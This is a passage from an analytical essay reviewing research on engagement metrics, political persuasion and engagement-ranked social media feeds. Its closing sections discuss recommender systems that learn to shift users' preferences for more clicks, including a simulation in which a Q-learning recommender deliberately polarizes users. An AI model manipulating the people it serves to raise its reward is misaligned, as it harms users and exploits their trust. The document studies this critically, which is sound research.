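| Percentage points | Average effect | Standard deviation | Gain from choosing by a metric with r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
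| 2018, races below the presidency | 2.3 | 1.5 | 0.73 |
| 2020, races below the presidency | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.24 |
| 2020, presidential race | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.15 |

The differences are small in absolute terms, but ads 50% better than average are common, which matters to a campaign that shows an ad to millions of people.

These figures make the Priorities USA result look even weaker. When a yes-or-no question splits people evenly, the result for a group of 683 has a standard error of 1.9 points from chance alone. If the five ads differed as little in persuasiveness as other presidential ads that year, a perfect correlation between Twitter metrics and true persuasiveness would have been measured, on average, as only about 0.16. Asking about voting intentions beforehand would have reduced the noise, but probably not by enough.

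The Harmony Labs test had a better chance of detecting a correlation. If it split its 10,000 respondents evenly among the 18 videos and one control group, and the videos varied as much in persuasiveness as the 2018 ads, a perfect correlation would have appeared as about 0.57 and a true correlation of 0.3 as about 0.17. But 18 videos are too few to distinguish 0.17 from zero. Reliably detecting a correlation of 0.3 takes about 85 messages, even if the researchers know exactly how persuasive each one is.

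Hewitt and colleagues tested whether an ad's visible features predicted its effect, though they did not compare persuasion with engagement. Assistants rated the ads for tone, emotion, use of facts, type of messenger, production quality and other features that scholars and campaign staff believe matter. Only one of 39 checks gave a consistent, statistically significant result across all the elections it covered: "pushier" ads made people like the candidate more, but didn't reliably win more votes. Features associated with stronger effects in 2018 were often not associated with them in 2020.

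This is indirect evidence against using engagement as a proxy for persuasion. People presumably like and share an ad because of qualities they can see in it, such as anger or humour. If the link between those qualities and persuasion changes from one election to the next, the link between engagement and persuasion probably changes too, and a campaign could not measure r once and rely on it afterwards. However, likes and shares may reflect some quality that the assistants missed.

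The research team overlapped with the people behind the Harmony Labs test. Slides from Swayable list both Coffman and Lubin among its members, so the two pieces of evidence are not fully independent.

### A million views in Florida

All of this evidence comes from surveys, but Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) used election results in *Does Digital Advertising Affect Vote Choice?* Just before the 2018 congressional elections, they worked with a Democratic-leaning group that was running two ads about gun control on Facebook and Instagram. They randomly assigned 210 Florida ZIP codes to get one ad, the other or neither, and compared the Democratic vote share in the precincts inside them.

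The ads had over 1.1 million views of at least three seconds. The estimated effect was −0.04 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.85, so the ads could have changed the Democrats' result by anywhere from −1.7 to +1.6 points.

| | Armed teachers ad | School lockdown ad |
|---|---|---|
| Views of at least three seconds | 611,732 | 516,746 |
| Full views | 70,266 | 47,647 |
| Clicks | 24,832 | 17,185 |
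| Estimated effect on vote share, in points | −0.16 | +0.07 |
| Standard error | 1.09 | 0.96 |

Each ad had a budget of $30,000, and the first got about 45% more clicks. A team choosing by engagement would have dropped the second. The ads' estimated effects on votes differ by much less than the uncertainty in each estimate, so the vote results are no reason to prefer either ad.

The million views also make the potential for persuasion seem larger than it was. About 823,000 voters lived in the targeted ZIP codes, and there were only about 118,000 full views. If all those voters had turned out, raising the Democratic share by one point would have required about one in fourteen full views to switch someone's vote from Republican to Democrat.

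Coppock and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment alone had only a 21% chance of detecting a one-point effect. Combining it with three earlier experiments gives an estimate of 0.7 points. An effect of that size would be worthwhile, since they calculate that the ads would then cost less than $9 per vote. The Florida result is therefore good evidence that a million views need not have a large effect, but it does not rule out a small one.

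### Who does the engaging

A likely reason for a weak correlation is that much of the engagement comes from people who already agree. Suppose, using invented numbers, that two versions of a pro-tram video each reach 60,000 tram supporters and 40,000 undecided people.

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Likes from supporters | 3,000 | 2,400 |
| Likes from undecided people | 200 | 400 |
| Total likes | 3,200 | 2,800 |

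Version B of the video appeals to twice as many persuadable people, but version A gets more likes because the total mostly reflects how much supporters enjoyed the video. If what supporters enjoy is unrelated to what convinces everyone else, the correlation between likes and persuasion will be close to zero. It will be negative only if what supporters enjoy also puts other people off.

The Priorities USA test somewhat supports this. Its analytics director, Nick Ahamed, said the Lincoln Project had been more effective at motivating people who already leaned towards Biden. Galen said Twitter gave the group's 2.7 million followers there the energy they craved.

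Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, found that presidential campaigns also aimed most of their ads at their own supporters. A campaign that counts clicks on such ads is therefore largely measuring the response of people who already support it. The study followed 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users before the 2020 presidential election, and removed political ads from the feeds of a random subset for six weeks. Of the presidential ads that Facebook users in the control group saw, 46% asked for donations and 26% tried to persuade. Removing political ads had no measurable effect on political attitudes, knowledge or behaviour, but the experiment covered all political ads and did not compare popular ones with unpopular ones.

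Fundraising and collecting e-mail addresses are sensible aims for a campaign, and engagement may be a good measure of progress towards them. Barrett and McGregor (2025), in *No Better Than Soup?*, call these aims "instrumental" and ask whether they differ from persuasion. They showed people Facebook ads from the Biden and Trump campaigns, or an ad for a can of soup. Using factor analysis, which groups survey questions whose answers tend to rise and fall together, they found that instrumental and persuasive outcomes were related but distinct.

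That result is about differences between people, who may back a candidate without wanting to give money. It doesn't show that ads that raise more money persuade less. The experiment couldn't settle that, because no type of ad had an overall effect on either outcome compared with the soup.

Direct evidence would require knowing what people thought before they liked or shared each message, which the Twitter and Facebook counts in the two political tests don't show. Prior agreement also can't easily explain Tucker's result, since few people hold strong views about deodorant. Her explanation, that outrageousness attracts viewers without persuading them, doesn't depend on who already agreed. Both processes could operate in politics at once.

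### Cheap metrics that do predict purchases

The best evidence on the other side comes from commercial advertising. In *Predicted Incrementality by Experimentation (PIE) for Ad Measurement*, Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2026) used 2,226 randomized experiments on Meta's platforms to train a model that predicts how many extra purchases or other actions an ad campaign causes per dollar. The model's inputs were facts about each campaign, such as its budget and industry, and metrics that Meta can compute without a control group, such as the click-through rate and the purchase rate among targeted users.

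The simplest form of the method shows why it can work. Suppose that in past experiments, people in the control groups bought 80% as often as people in the groups assigned to see ads. A new campaign has no control group, and 2.5% of the people it targets buy something. The model estimates that 80% of those buyers, or 2% of the people targeted, would have bought anyway, and that the ads caused the other 0.5% to buy. The full model varies the correction according to each campaign's features.

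Predictions for campaigns outside the training data had an R² of 0.88, meaning that they accounted for 88% of the variation in effects between campaigns. The industry's usual measure, which credits an ad with any purchase made within seven days of a click on it, had an R² of 0.19. That measure includes purchases by people who would have bought anyway, like the shoppers who searched for eBay by name. But a model can learn to correct this error if it follows a pattern. Click rates can help predict an ad's effect even when the clicks cause no purchases, because the same underlying interests affect who clicks and how much the ads achieve.

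A metric that predicts persuasion poorly by itself can still be useful in combination with others. The Harmony Labs test compared engagement with persuasion directly, but its result doesn't rule out that a model trained on hundreds of similar tests could learn something useful from the same clicks and shares.

Such a model must be trained on many experiments. Its R² was only 0.37 with 50 experiments and 0.72 with 400. R² also fell to 0.72 for advertisers the model had never seen, and dropped by 21 percentage points when it predicted campaigns from a year missing from its training data. Gordon and colleagues warn against assuming that the same figures would hold on other platforms. All three have ties to the industry. Moakler works at Meta, and the other two hold positions at Amazon, which uses a version of the model.

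Purchases are an easier target than beliefs for several reasons, the biggest being that the "cheap metrics" include purchases. An online shop logs every sale, so the model starts from what the targeted people did and only has to estimate how much of it would have happened anyway. No platform logs beliefs, so clicks and watch time would have to stand in for both the outcome and the missing control group.

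The effects of commercial campaigns also vary more than those of political ads. Extra sales per dollar can differ enormously between a cheap game and an expensive holiday, while the political ads in Hewitt and colleagues' archive had true effects within a few points of one another. Gordon and colleagues' simulations show that their method works better when effects differ widely. A high R² across thousands of dissimilar campaigns therefore doesn't show that the model could predict which of two versions of the same ad would work better, which political campaigns often have to decide.

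A purchase is also easier to interpret than a comment. Any sale benefits the seller, whoever the buyer is, while a comment on a political video may come from someone it persuaded or from an opponent. A sale also lasts unless the buyer returns the product, whereas a voter who finds an ad convincing in early October may have gone back to their old opinion by election day.

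## Whether feeds ranked by engagement have changed beliefs

A single ad rarely moves opinion by more than a point or two, but a feed can show someone thousands of posts in a few weeks, so small effects could add up. Researchers have measured the combined effect in randomized experiments, most of which compare a feed ranked for engagement with a chronological feed of the accounts a person follows.

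### Turning the ranking off

During the 2020 US election, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues ran a large experiment with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, which they report in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (2023). They moved a random group of consenting users from ranked feeds to chronological ones. These users spent much less time on the platforms and were less active on them. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, but the amount of uncivil content they saw on Facebook fell. The researchers detected no effect on polarization or political attitudes.

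This is what the attention-capture claim predicts: the ranking held people's time, and their opinions were about the same with or without it. Other experiments from the same collaboration removed reshared posts or reduced posts from like-minded sources. They found no change in political attitudes either, as Andrew Guess discussed in the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*

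However, the participants had been using ranked feeds before the experiment, many probably for years. If the ranking had already changed their views, removing it for a while would not necessarily change them back. So although removing the ranking had little effect, introducing it may have had a larger one.

Liu and colleagues (2025) used YouTube-style recommendations to test whether viewers become more extreme when recommendations keep agreeing with them. They reported limited effects on polarization after short exposure. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) call the results of such experiments on simulated platforms inconclusive and doubt that they carry over to real use. The experiments also varied how one-sided the recommendations were, but training on engagement might change other things too.

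### Turning the ranking on

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment on X that Nature Asia summarized, which tested both switching people to the ranked feed and switching them away from it. In July 2023 the survey company YouGov recruited Americans who used X at least several times a month. About 76% were on the default "For You" feed, which is ranked, and 24% had chosen the chronological "Following" feed. Without X's involvement, the researchers randomly assigned participants to one of the two feeds, regardless of which they had been using, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks.

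The 4,965 people who completed the final survey fell into four groups. Among those who started on the chronological feed, 580 switched to the ranked feed and 626 stayed. Among those who started on the ranked feed, 1,841 switched to the chronological feed and 1,918 stayed. The table shows each group's final survey answers and, for those who shared their X usernames, the accounts they followed.

| Percent | Stayed chronological | Switched ranking on | Stayed ranked | Switched ranking off |
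|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use X no less than before | 76.8 | 82.1 | 80.5 | 78.9 |
| Prioritize issues important to Republicans | 37.8 | 42.5 | 43.3 | 44.3 |
| Call the investigations into Trump unacceptable | 19.6 | 25.2 | 23.4 | 22.4 |
| Lack a positive view of Ukraine's president | 33.4 | 40.9 | 41.0 | 40.2 |
| Follow a conservative account | 8.0 | 11.7 | 9.8 | 10.0 |

All five differences between the first two columns are statistically significant, and none of those between the last two are. Some answers express attitudes, such as the view of President Zelensky, while others are closer to beliefs about the world, such as the belief that the investigations were an attempt to stop Trump's campaign.

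Gauthier and colleagues also combined related questions into indexes. Switching the ranking on raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.25) and moved an index of views on policy and current news 0.12 standard deviations in the conservative direction (0.04 to 0.21). Switching it off lowered engagement by 0.06 standard deviations and moved the index by 0.02, again in the conservative direction, but neither change was statistically significant. Neither switch measurably changed party identification or affective polarization, which is how much warmer people feel towards their own party than towards the other.

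Philine Widmer, one of the researchers, told Dolan (2026), in *X’s feed algorithm shifts users’ political opinions to the right*, that these effects are small by the usual conventions but appeared after only seven weeks, while people have used ranked feeds for years. The table gives some reason to doubt that years of use would do much more. After seven weeks, people who had switched the ranking on answered much like people who had been using it all along, as they would if most of the effect appeared early and then levelled off. But people chose their original feeds themselves, so the second and third columns could be similar by coincidence.

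### How well the result holds up

The engagement figure comes from survey questions about how people used X. Nobody checked it against X's logs, and people are often unsure how long they spend on an app. Posts in the ranked feed had nearly five times as many likes as posts in the chronological feed, but those likes came from everyone on X, so they show that the ranking favoured popular posts, not that participants clicked or liked more. Guess and colleagues have much stronger evidence on engagement because they used Meta's data.

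Participants also knew which feed they were on and might have tried to please the researchers, but if that explained the results, the people who switched the ranking off would probably have shifted too.

The estimated effect of switching on comes from about 1,200 people, and the estimated effect of switching off from about 3,800. A significant result in one group and a non-significant result in the other don't by themselves show that the two effects differ, because the smaller effect might be real but hard to detect. Researchers have to test the difference directly. Gauthier and colleagues ran such tests for their supplementary material, and their main estimates are enough to do a rough version.

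A direct test supports the asymmetry in political views. If switching off reversed switching on, the two effects would add up to zero. For the index of political views, they add up to 0.124 + 0.017 = 0.141. The P values imply standard errors of about 0.043 and 0.023, which combine to 0.049. The sum is 2.9 standard errors from zero, and chance alone would produce a sum at least that far from zero about four times in a thousand.

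The same calculation for engagement gives 0.140 − 0.055 = 0.085, with a standard error of about 0.065. This difference is only 1.3 standard errors from zero. Engagement may well have fallen as much when the ranking was turned off as it rose when the ranking was turned on, while political views did not shift back.

The test shows that the two groups of users responded differently, but not why. People who had chosen the chronological feed were older, better educated, more often white, and more likely to use X for news. The groups still responded differently when the researchers reweighted each to resemble the other on such characteristics. The researchers acknowledge that traits they did not measure, such as a desire for control, could have influenced both which feed people chose and how they reacted to a new one.

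About a fifth of participants dropped out between the surveys, and people who had to change feeds dropped out slightly more often (22.7% versus 20.9%). The researchers calculated how much selective dropout could have biased the estimates and concluded that it did not explain the results.

The shift came mainly from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed. Some of it was therefore probably reinforcement of conservative views. The effect on views of the Trump investigations, for example, was mainly on the harsher criticisms, which few people in the control group shared. The sample is too small to compare the parties reliably.

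### How an effect could outlast the ranking

Gauthier and colleagues explain the asymmetry by noting that the "For You" feed includes posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, including political activists, and that some users follow the activists they discover there. If these users later turn the ranking off, they still see the activists' posts in the chronological feed. This could explain why turning the ranking off had no detected effect on X, Facebook or Instagram.

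To check parts of this chain, the researchers listed the accounts followed by 2,387 participants who had shared their usernames. People who had switched the ranking on were 3.7 percentage points more likely to follow a conservative account, and the increase in activist accounts came entirely from conservative activists. The researchers also captured the first 100 posts on some participants' chronological feeds. After seven weeks, the share of posts from conservative accounts was 9.0 percentage points higher for people who had switched the ranking on than for people who had not, so the follows had changed what these people would see even with the ranking off.

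These samples are small. Only 556 of the people who started on the chronological feed shared their usernames, so a difference of 3.7 points comes to about ten people. Even fewer participants let the researchers capture their feeds. The University of St. Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026) states outright that the new follows explain the asymmetry. In Dolan's article, Widmer calls this "our proposed mechanism", which is closer to what the evidence supports.

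Other evidence supports the idea that following an account can change a person's mind. *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025) describes a field experiment with 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45 during the 2024 election campaign. The researchers encouraged some participants to follow progressive-minded video creators and gave them quizzes with incentives for paying attention. These participants' policy attitudes moved to the left. The researchers encouraged others to follow creators who almost never discussed politics, which helped separate the effect of the political videos from that of using social media more. Because of the incentives, the experiment tests the effect of videos that people actually watch, and users who follow an account unprompted may pay less attention.

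The mechanism would also help explain why leaving a platform can have effects that turning off its ranking does not, since leaving also cuts people off from the accounts they follow. Gauthier and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who deactivated Facebook in 2018 became less polarized.

None of this shows that the change in opinion among X users was durable. The people who switched the ranking on answered the final survey while they were still using it. Gauthier and colleagues describe the effects as persistent because people who switched it off kept their views, but those were different people with a different history. A direct test would turn the ranking on for one group, turn it off again, and survey them a few months later. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the sociologist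 Celia Díaz Catalán likewise said that nobody knows whether the effect lasts, grows or fades.

### Changing which political posts people see

Ranked and chronological feeds differ in many ways. On X, the ranked feed contained 58% fewer posts from news organizations than the chronological feed, 27% more from political activists and 22% more from entertainment accounts, so any or all of these differences could have caused the opinion shift. Other researchers have changed one kind of post at a time and left the rest of the ranked feed mostly unchanged.

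Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues did this without X's help in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), which *Science* published in revised form in 2025. Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted their "For You" feed and sent it to a language model. The model checked each political post for eight features, such as hostility to the other party, support for partisan violence and opposition to bipartisanship, and flagged any post with at least four.

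The experiment followed 1,256 people for ten days each in the summer of 2024. The researchers left their feeds unchanged for the first three days. For the next seven, the extension pushed flagged posts far down the feed for some participants and added more flagged posts for others. Each treatment had its own control group. In surveys the day after the experiment, participants rated how warmly they felt towards supporters of the other party, from 0 to 100 degrees.

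| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Participants, including controls | 727 | 529 |
| Change in exposure to hostile posts | −91.2% | +23.1% |
| Warmth towards the other party | +2.11 degrees | −2.48 degrees |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.15 to 4.06 | −4.79 to −0.17 |
| Anger, reported while scrolling (0 to 100) | −5.05 points | +5.13 points |

Either result on warmth would be weak evidence alone, because both confidence intervals almost reach zero. Together they are fairly convincing, since two separate samples moved in opposite directions as predicted, and questions placed inside the feed gave similar results. It is odd, though, that adding 23% more hostile posts had about as large an effect as removing 91% of them. The added posts agreed with the participant's own politics, which may have strengthened their effect. The estimates are also imprecise, so the two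 true effects could differ considerably in size.

About three-quarters of participants said they hadn't noticed any effect on their experience of X, so few can have been giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. The effects on anger and sadness had disappeared by the final survey. The effect on warmth remained, but the interval was only one day.

The 2024 version of the paper reports no significant effect on time spent, likes, reposts or number of visits. Coverage of the published version describes a small drop in use. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* reports that people shown fewer hostile posts spent less time on X and gave fewer likes. According to ScienceBlog, they engaged at slightly higher rates with the posts they saw. So training a ranker on total time or total likes would somewhat favor keeping the hostile posts, while training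 it on the rate of engagement per post might not.

Stray and colleagues ran a longer experiment with more kinds of change. They recruited Americans who used Facebook, Reddit or X on a desktop computer, and analysed 9,386 people who kept a browser extension installed for at least a week. From September 2024 to February 2025, the extension altered the feeds of about 70% of them in one of five ways:

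- It moved constructive posts and comments up.
- It moved constructive ones up and hostile ones down.
- It added posts that contradicted stereotypes about the two parties.
- It replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to value.
- It added news from 95 credible sources across the political spectrum.

On average, the five changes reduced affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations and narrowed the gap in warmth between the two parties by about 1.5 degrees, both small effects. Only the second and fifth changes had significant effects by themselves, of 0.042 and 0.044 standard deviations. The researchers detected no effect on how much people knew about the news, the only outcome that measured factual knowledge, even among those whose feeds included more news.

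People with altered feeds spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. Lower polarization therefore came with less engagement on Facebook but more on X. This pattern is hard to reconcile with a general rule that engagement and polarization rise and fall together.

The extra time people spent on X also conflicts with the published result of Piccardi and colleagues, in which a less hostile feed on X slightly reduced viewing time. A week may be too short to judge the effect on viewing time, because users take around three months to adjust to a new ranking, according to industry experience that Stray and colleagues cite. The treatments also differed, since most of the longer experiment's rankers added or promoted posts as well as removing them. People with altered feeds reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, so the extra time on X does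 not indicate that they were happier there.

### Belief change as a by-product

Feeds can change opinions, at least somewhat. A ranker can do this without being trained to persuade, just by showing people a different mix of messages, some of which are persuasive.

Suppose a user sees 50 posts a week about whether a new tram line will cut traffic, and each post moves their belief 0.02 points in the direction the post argues for. Suppose also that these effects add up without fading. The figures are invented. The same ranker, trained only to predict replies, runs in two cities. In one, angry posts by the tram's opponents get a lot of replies, while in the other, jokes by its supporters do.

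| | Posts for the tram | Posts against the tram | Change in belief after seven weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological feed, either city | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| Ranked feed, city with angry opponents | 20 | 30 | −1.4 |
| Ranked feed, city with funny supporters | 30 | 20 | +1.4 |

The ranker moves opinion in opposite directions in the two cities, depending on who writes the posts that get replies. A ranker trained to raise belief in the tram would push opinion the same way in both. It would also favour the posts with the largest effect on readers, which might get few replies, and show them to people who were still undecided.

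The X experiment found a difference in opinion, which contradicts the attention-capture claim, but that doesn't show that the ranker learned to persuade. In the simplest reading, the activists were the ones trying to change opinions, and the ranker gave them a larger audience because their posts drew reactions. This is a third possibility beside the two claims about training on engagement, and it fits Milli and colleagues' finding that engagement ranking favours hostile political posts.

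Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, told Science Media Centre Spain that the changes in attitude may be a by-product of competition for attention, and that ranking by engagement could favour other political views in countries where different content is popular. Repeating the X experiment in such a country would be a good test of this, but nobody has done it. The experiment with progressive creators does show that following accounts can also move people to the left.

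The content of the X feed partly supports this reading. Ranking raised conservative posts from 14.6% to 17.1% of the feed, but liberal posts were still almost twice as common, at 33%. A system optimized to make people conservative could presumably have raised the conservative share further. Ranking promoted conservative and liberal activists by about three percentage points each, yet participants responded by following more conservative activists but not more liberal ones.

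Opinions also did not simply follow exposure. Among Democrats, the conservative share of political posts rose from 5.4% on the chronological feed to 9.3% on the ranked one, while among Republicans and independents it rose only from 52.4% to 54.2%. Democrats saw the larger change in content but hardly changed their views, which in McGuire's terms means they received the messages but did not yield to them.

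The content of the feed seems to have affected people's views, not only the amount of time they spent on X. When Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for how much people used X by the end of the experiment, the estimated effects on their views remained. This check is imperfect because the feed itself changed how much people used X.

By-products could be larger across a whole platform than in any of these experiments, which changed the feeds of a few thousand people and left everyone else's the same. Stray and colleagues point out that if a platform changed its ranking for all users, politicians and other creators would adapt what they posted. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) estimates another platform-wide effect by modelling an entire online debate. In the model, giving everyone a chronological feed makes the debate less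 segregated, although Gauthier and colleagues found no effect on individual users' polarization. The model describes the structure of the debate, not people's beliefs, so it can't show that opinions would change too.

### Whether X ranked only for engagement

The by-product account assumes that X ranked posts to increase engagement. Gauthier and colleagues warn that their results may depend on the platform owner's preferences, and Elon Musk had bought the company more than six months before the experiment. If X had deliberately favoured conservative posts, the ranking would have been a means of persuasion, and the experiment would provide little evidence about what training on engagement does.

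Some evidence suggests that X had other aims. The code it published in 2023 multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts, regardless of how a reader was predicted to react. The sharp drop in posts from news organizations could have come from a rule against news outlets, or from a ranker trained to keep people on X, since news posts often link to other sites. Stray and colleagues found that four of their five changes appeared to increase time on X, which suggests that X was getting less viewing time than it could have. It may have been pursuing something else, optimizing for replies and likes instead of minutes, or simply using a ranker that was not very good.

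The timing suggests that Musk's politics don't explain everything. Gauthier and colleagues cite an earlier study which found that Twitter's ranking, introduced in 2016, already favoured right-wing content before Musk bought the company. Their own experiment ended about ten months before Musk publicly endorsed Trump, though he could have influenced the ranking without announcing his support.

*Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) examines which accounts gained visibility from Twitter's ranking in early 2023. Right-leaning accounts gained more than left-leaning ones, but the difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for whether Musk had replied to or retweeted an account, whether it was verified, and how it posted. Accounts with more agitating posts gained more visibility, as one would expect if posts were ranked by engagement. Paying for verification made no difference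 compared with being unverified, even though the ranking code included a multiplier for paying accounts. The study is observational, and controlling for Musk's attention may remove part of the political effect the study is meant to isolate, since he may have chosen whom to reply to partly based on their politics.

A reply from Musk, X's most prominent user, brings an account many new readers, whose likes and comments would raise its predicted engagement without any special treatment. X could also have directly boosted the accounts he replied to. To separate these explanations, someone would have to rerun the ranker from that summer using only its engagement predictions and see whether the feed still leaned the same way.

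## Whether long-run engagement rewards changing the user

If X's ranker changed opinions only as a by-product of predicting reactions, its training did not favour posts for how they would change the reader. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argues in *Human Compatible* (2019) that training can favour posts for this reason. He writes that the best way to get more clicks is "to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", rather than to show people what they already like. He adds that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable, and he believes that social media algorithms have already pushed users toward such views.

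The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The system maximizes engagement over time.
2. Some users are easier to engage or predict than others.
3. The system can move users towards the state in which they are easier to engage.
4. So training will find ways to move them.

Russell describes algorithms that maximize the probability of a click on the items they present. Training a model only to predict the next click doesn't reward it for showing a post that will make someone click more next month, so the argument doesn't apply to it directly. But companies choose between such models with A/B tests that can last for weeks, and some now train models on longer horizons. So "over time" is accurate for models trained on longer horizons and partly accurate for next-click models chosen by A/B tests.

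Users differ in how easy they are to engage, which is best measured by the highest click rate a ranker can reach after learning their habits. Predictability is a poorer measure, because someone who never clicks is perfectly predictable but worth nothing to the company. Suppose one person clicks on half of everything, while another clicks on 90% of political posts and 10% of the rest. On a feed that is half politics, both click half the time. By showing only political posts, a ranker can raise the second person's rate to 90%, at least until those posts run out, but no selection of posts will raise the first person's rate.

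It is harder to know whether a feed can turn the first person into the second. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *is there evidence that recommender systems are changing*, argues that this is difficult and that noise and the larger gains from matching people's present tastes would swamp any benefit. The point about noise is weak for a very large platform. *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, Zuo and colleagues, 2023) reports that a 0.01% improvement in retention is statistically significant at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company. The point about larger gains is stronger, because training will usually take the easy gains first. The post also notes that a system can raise later clicks by introducing someone to a YouTube channel they hadn't heard of, which informs them without changing their tastes.

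Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion doesn't follow automatically. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, call an incentive "present" if some behaviour would raise the system's performance, "revealed" if the system would learn that behaviour given enough training, and "pursued" if it does so. The premises establish only that an incentive to change users is present.

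### When a shift pays for itself

Take a mixed feed that earns 0.5 clicks per session. A shifting feed shows the same user material that they don't yet like much. It earns 0.4 clicks per session for ten sessions, by which time the user has acquired a taste for the material, and 0.7 per session afterwards. (The figures are invented.)

| Total clicks after | Mixed feed | Shifting feed, lasting change | Shifting feed, change wears off after three sessions |
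|---|---|---|---|
| 10 sessions | 5.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 15 sessions | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.1 |
| 20 sessions | 10.0 | 11.0 | 9.6 |
| 50 sessions | 25.0 | 32.0 | 24.6 |

The shifting feed loses one click over the first ten sessions and then gains 0.2 per session, so it breaks even at 15 sessions and comes out ahead only after that. If the change wears off within five sessions and the user goes back to 0.5 clicks, the feed never makes up the lost click. An engagement objective therefore rewards changing this user only if its horizon is long enough and the change lasts long enough.

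The length of an A/B test matters in the same way. A two-week test covers 14 sessions for a user who opens the app once a day, and the shifting feed gets 6.8 clicks to the other feed's 7. For a user who opens it five times a day, the test covers 70 sessions, and the shifting feed gets 46 clicks to the other's 35. So a short test could favour changing the tastes of the heaviest users, provided their tastes change as much per session as everyone else's.

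Reinforcement learning often sets the horizon with a discount factor, γ, which multiplies a reward's value by γ for each session of delay. If the change is permanent and there is no end date, the shifting feed loses 0.1 × (1 − γ¹⁰)/(1 − γ) and gains 0.2 × γ¹⁰/(1 − γ) relative to the mixed feed. The gain exceeds the loss when 3γ¹⁰ > 1, which requires γ to be above about 0.90. At γ = 0, only the present session counts, so the mixed feed always scores higher.

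### What simulated recommenders learned

Researchers have used simulations, where they know the users' true tastes, to test whether learning systems find strategies that raise long-run engagement by changing the user. They had to decide how recommendations affect users in each simulation, so interpreting the results requires separating what the system learned from what the researchers assumed.

Krueger and colleagues studied systems that are supposed to ignore the future. In one test, a learner plays a prisoner's dilemma against its past self. Cooperating loses it half a point now and gains it a full point in the next round, so a learner trained only on the present round should defect, and standard short-horizon learners did. The researchers then added an outer loop that ran many learners in parallel and repeatedly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations,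 the learners often cooperated, although each was still trained only on the present round. One short-horizon method, Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from experience, cooperated in three of five runs without any outer loop.

They ran the same comparison on a simulated news service, whose recommender tried to predict what each user would click. Showing an article on a topic always increased the user's interest in it, and users who saw topics they disliked came back less, so some shift occurred with or without the outer loop. With the outer loop, predictions became accurate sooner, and users' interests drifted faster and further. Among equally accurate learners, the outer loop increased the drift only for those that were right more than 60% of the time.

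A company's repeated A/B tests are also an outer loop, so they could favour a ranker that changes users even if every candidate predicts only the next click. This is the best reply to the objection that most recommenders optimise only for the short term, though selection by A/B test is much slower and noisier than in the simulation. The simulated service could also raise its accuracy in an easier way, by driving away users who were hard to predict. A company that did the same would lower its total clicks and daily users, which would count against the change if it tracked either metric.

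Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, gave their system a long horizon from the start, with almost no discounting of later rewards (γ = 0.999). It showed each user 30 posts, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and got a point for every click. A "strong left" user began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing post, 10% for a centrist post and 10% for a right-wing post. Every right-wing post shown to a left-wing user raised their chance of clicking on left-wing posts, up to 75%. Left-wing posts likewise made right-wing users more likely to click on right-wing posts. They based this rule on research which found that seeing opposing views on social media can make people more polarized.

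Suppose each opposing post multiplies the user's click rate by 1.1 (an invented figure). Seven right-wing posts then raise the strong-left user's rate from 40% to the 75% ceiling. Showing these instead of left-wing posts loses about two clicks at first, but each of the remaining 23 recommendations then has a 75% chance of a click. The expected total is about 18 clicks, compared with 12 from showing only left-wing posts.

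The system used Q-learning and found a strategy of this kind by trial and error. It first showed left-wing users mostly centrist and left-wing posts, which revealed their leanings. In the second quarter of the session it showed them mainly right-wing posts, and in the second half mainly left-wing ones. It did the opposite with right-wing users. Centrists couldn't be polarized under the rules, and the system showed them posts they liked. The same phases appeared with users who weren't part of its training.

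Kasirzadeh and Evans built the polarizing effect into their simulation, and the algorithm learned a plan for using it. But the simulation also met both conditions in the break-even example, since the horizon covered the whole session and nothing made the induced change fade. They chose a simple form of Q-learning because it provably converges on the best strategy, so their result shows what was optimal under the simulation's rules. A large neural network trained on noisy logs might not find that strategy.

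The size of the incentive is unclear even in this simulation. A crude alternative, which recommended posts at random for the first ten and then stuck with whatever had worked best, got a similar number of clicks. Kasirzadeh and Evans find it worrying that their system kept choosing the manipulative strategy when another one was about as good. However, roughly a third of the random posts would come from the opposing side, so the alternative also polarized its users by accident. We therefore can't infer from its results how many clicks a system that didn't change users' politics would have got.

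Their definition of "user tampering" is useful outside the simulation. A recommender exploits user tampering if it recommends something different from what the same training would have produced in a world where recommendations didn't affect users' later preferences. The definition separates a strategy of changing people from incidental changes in them.

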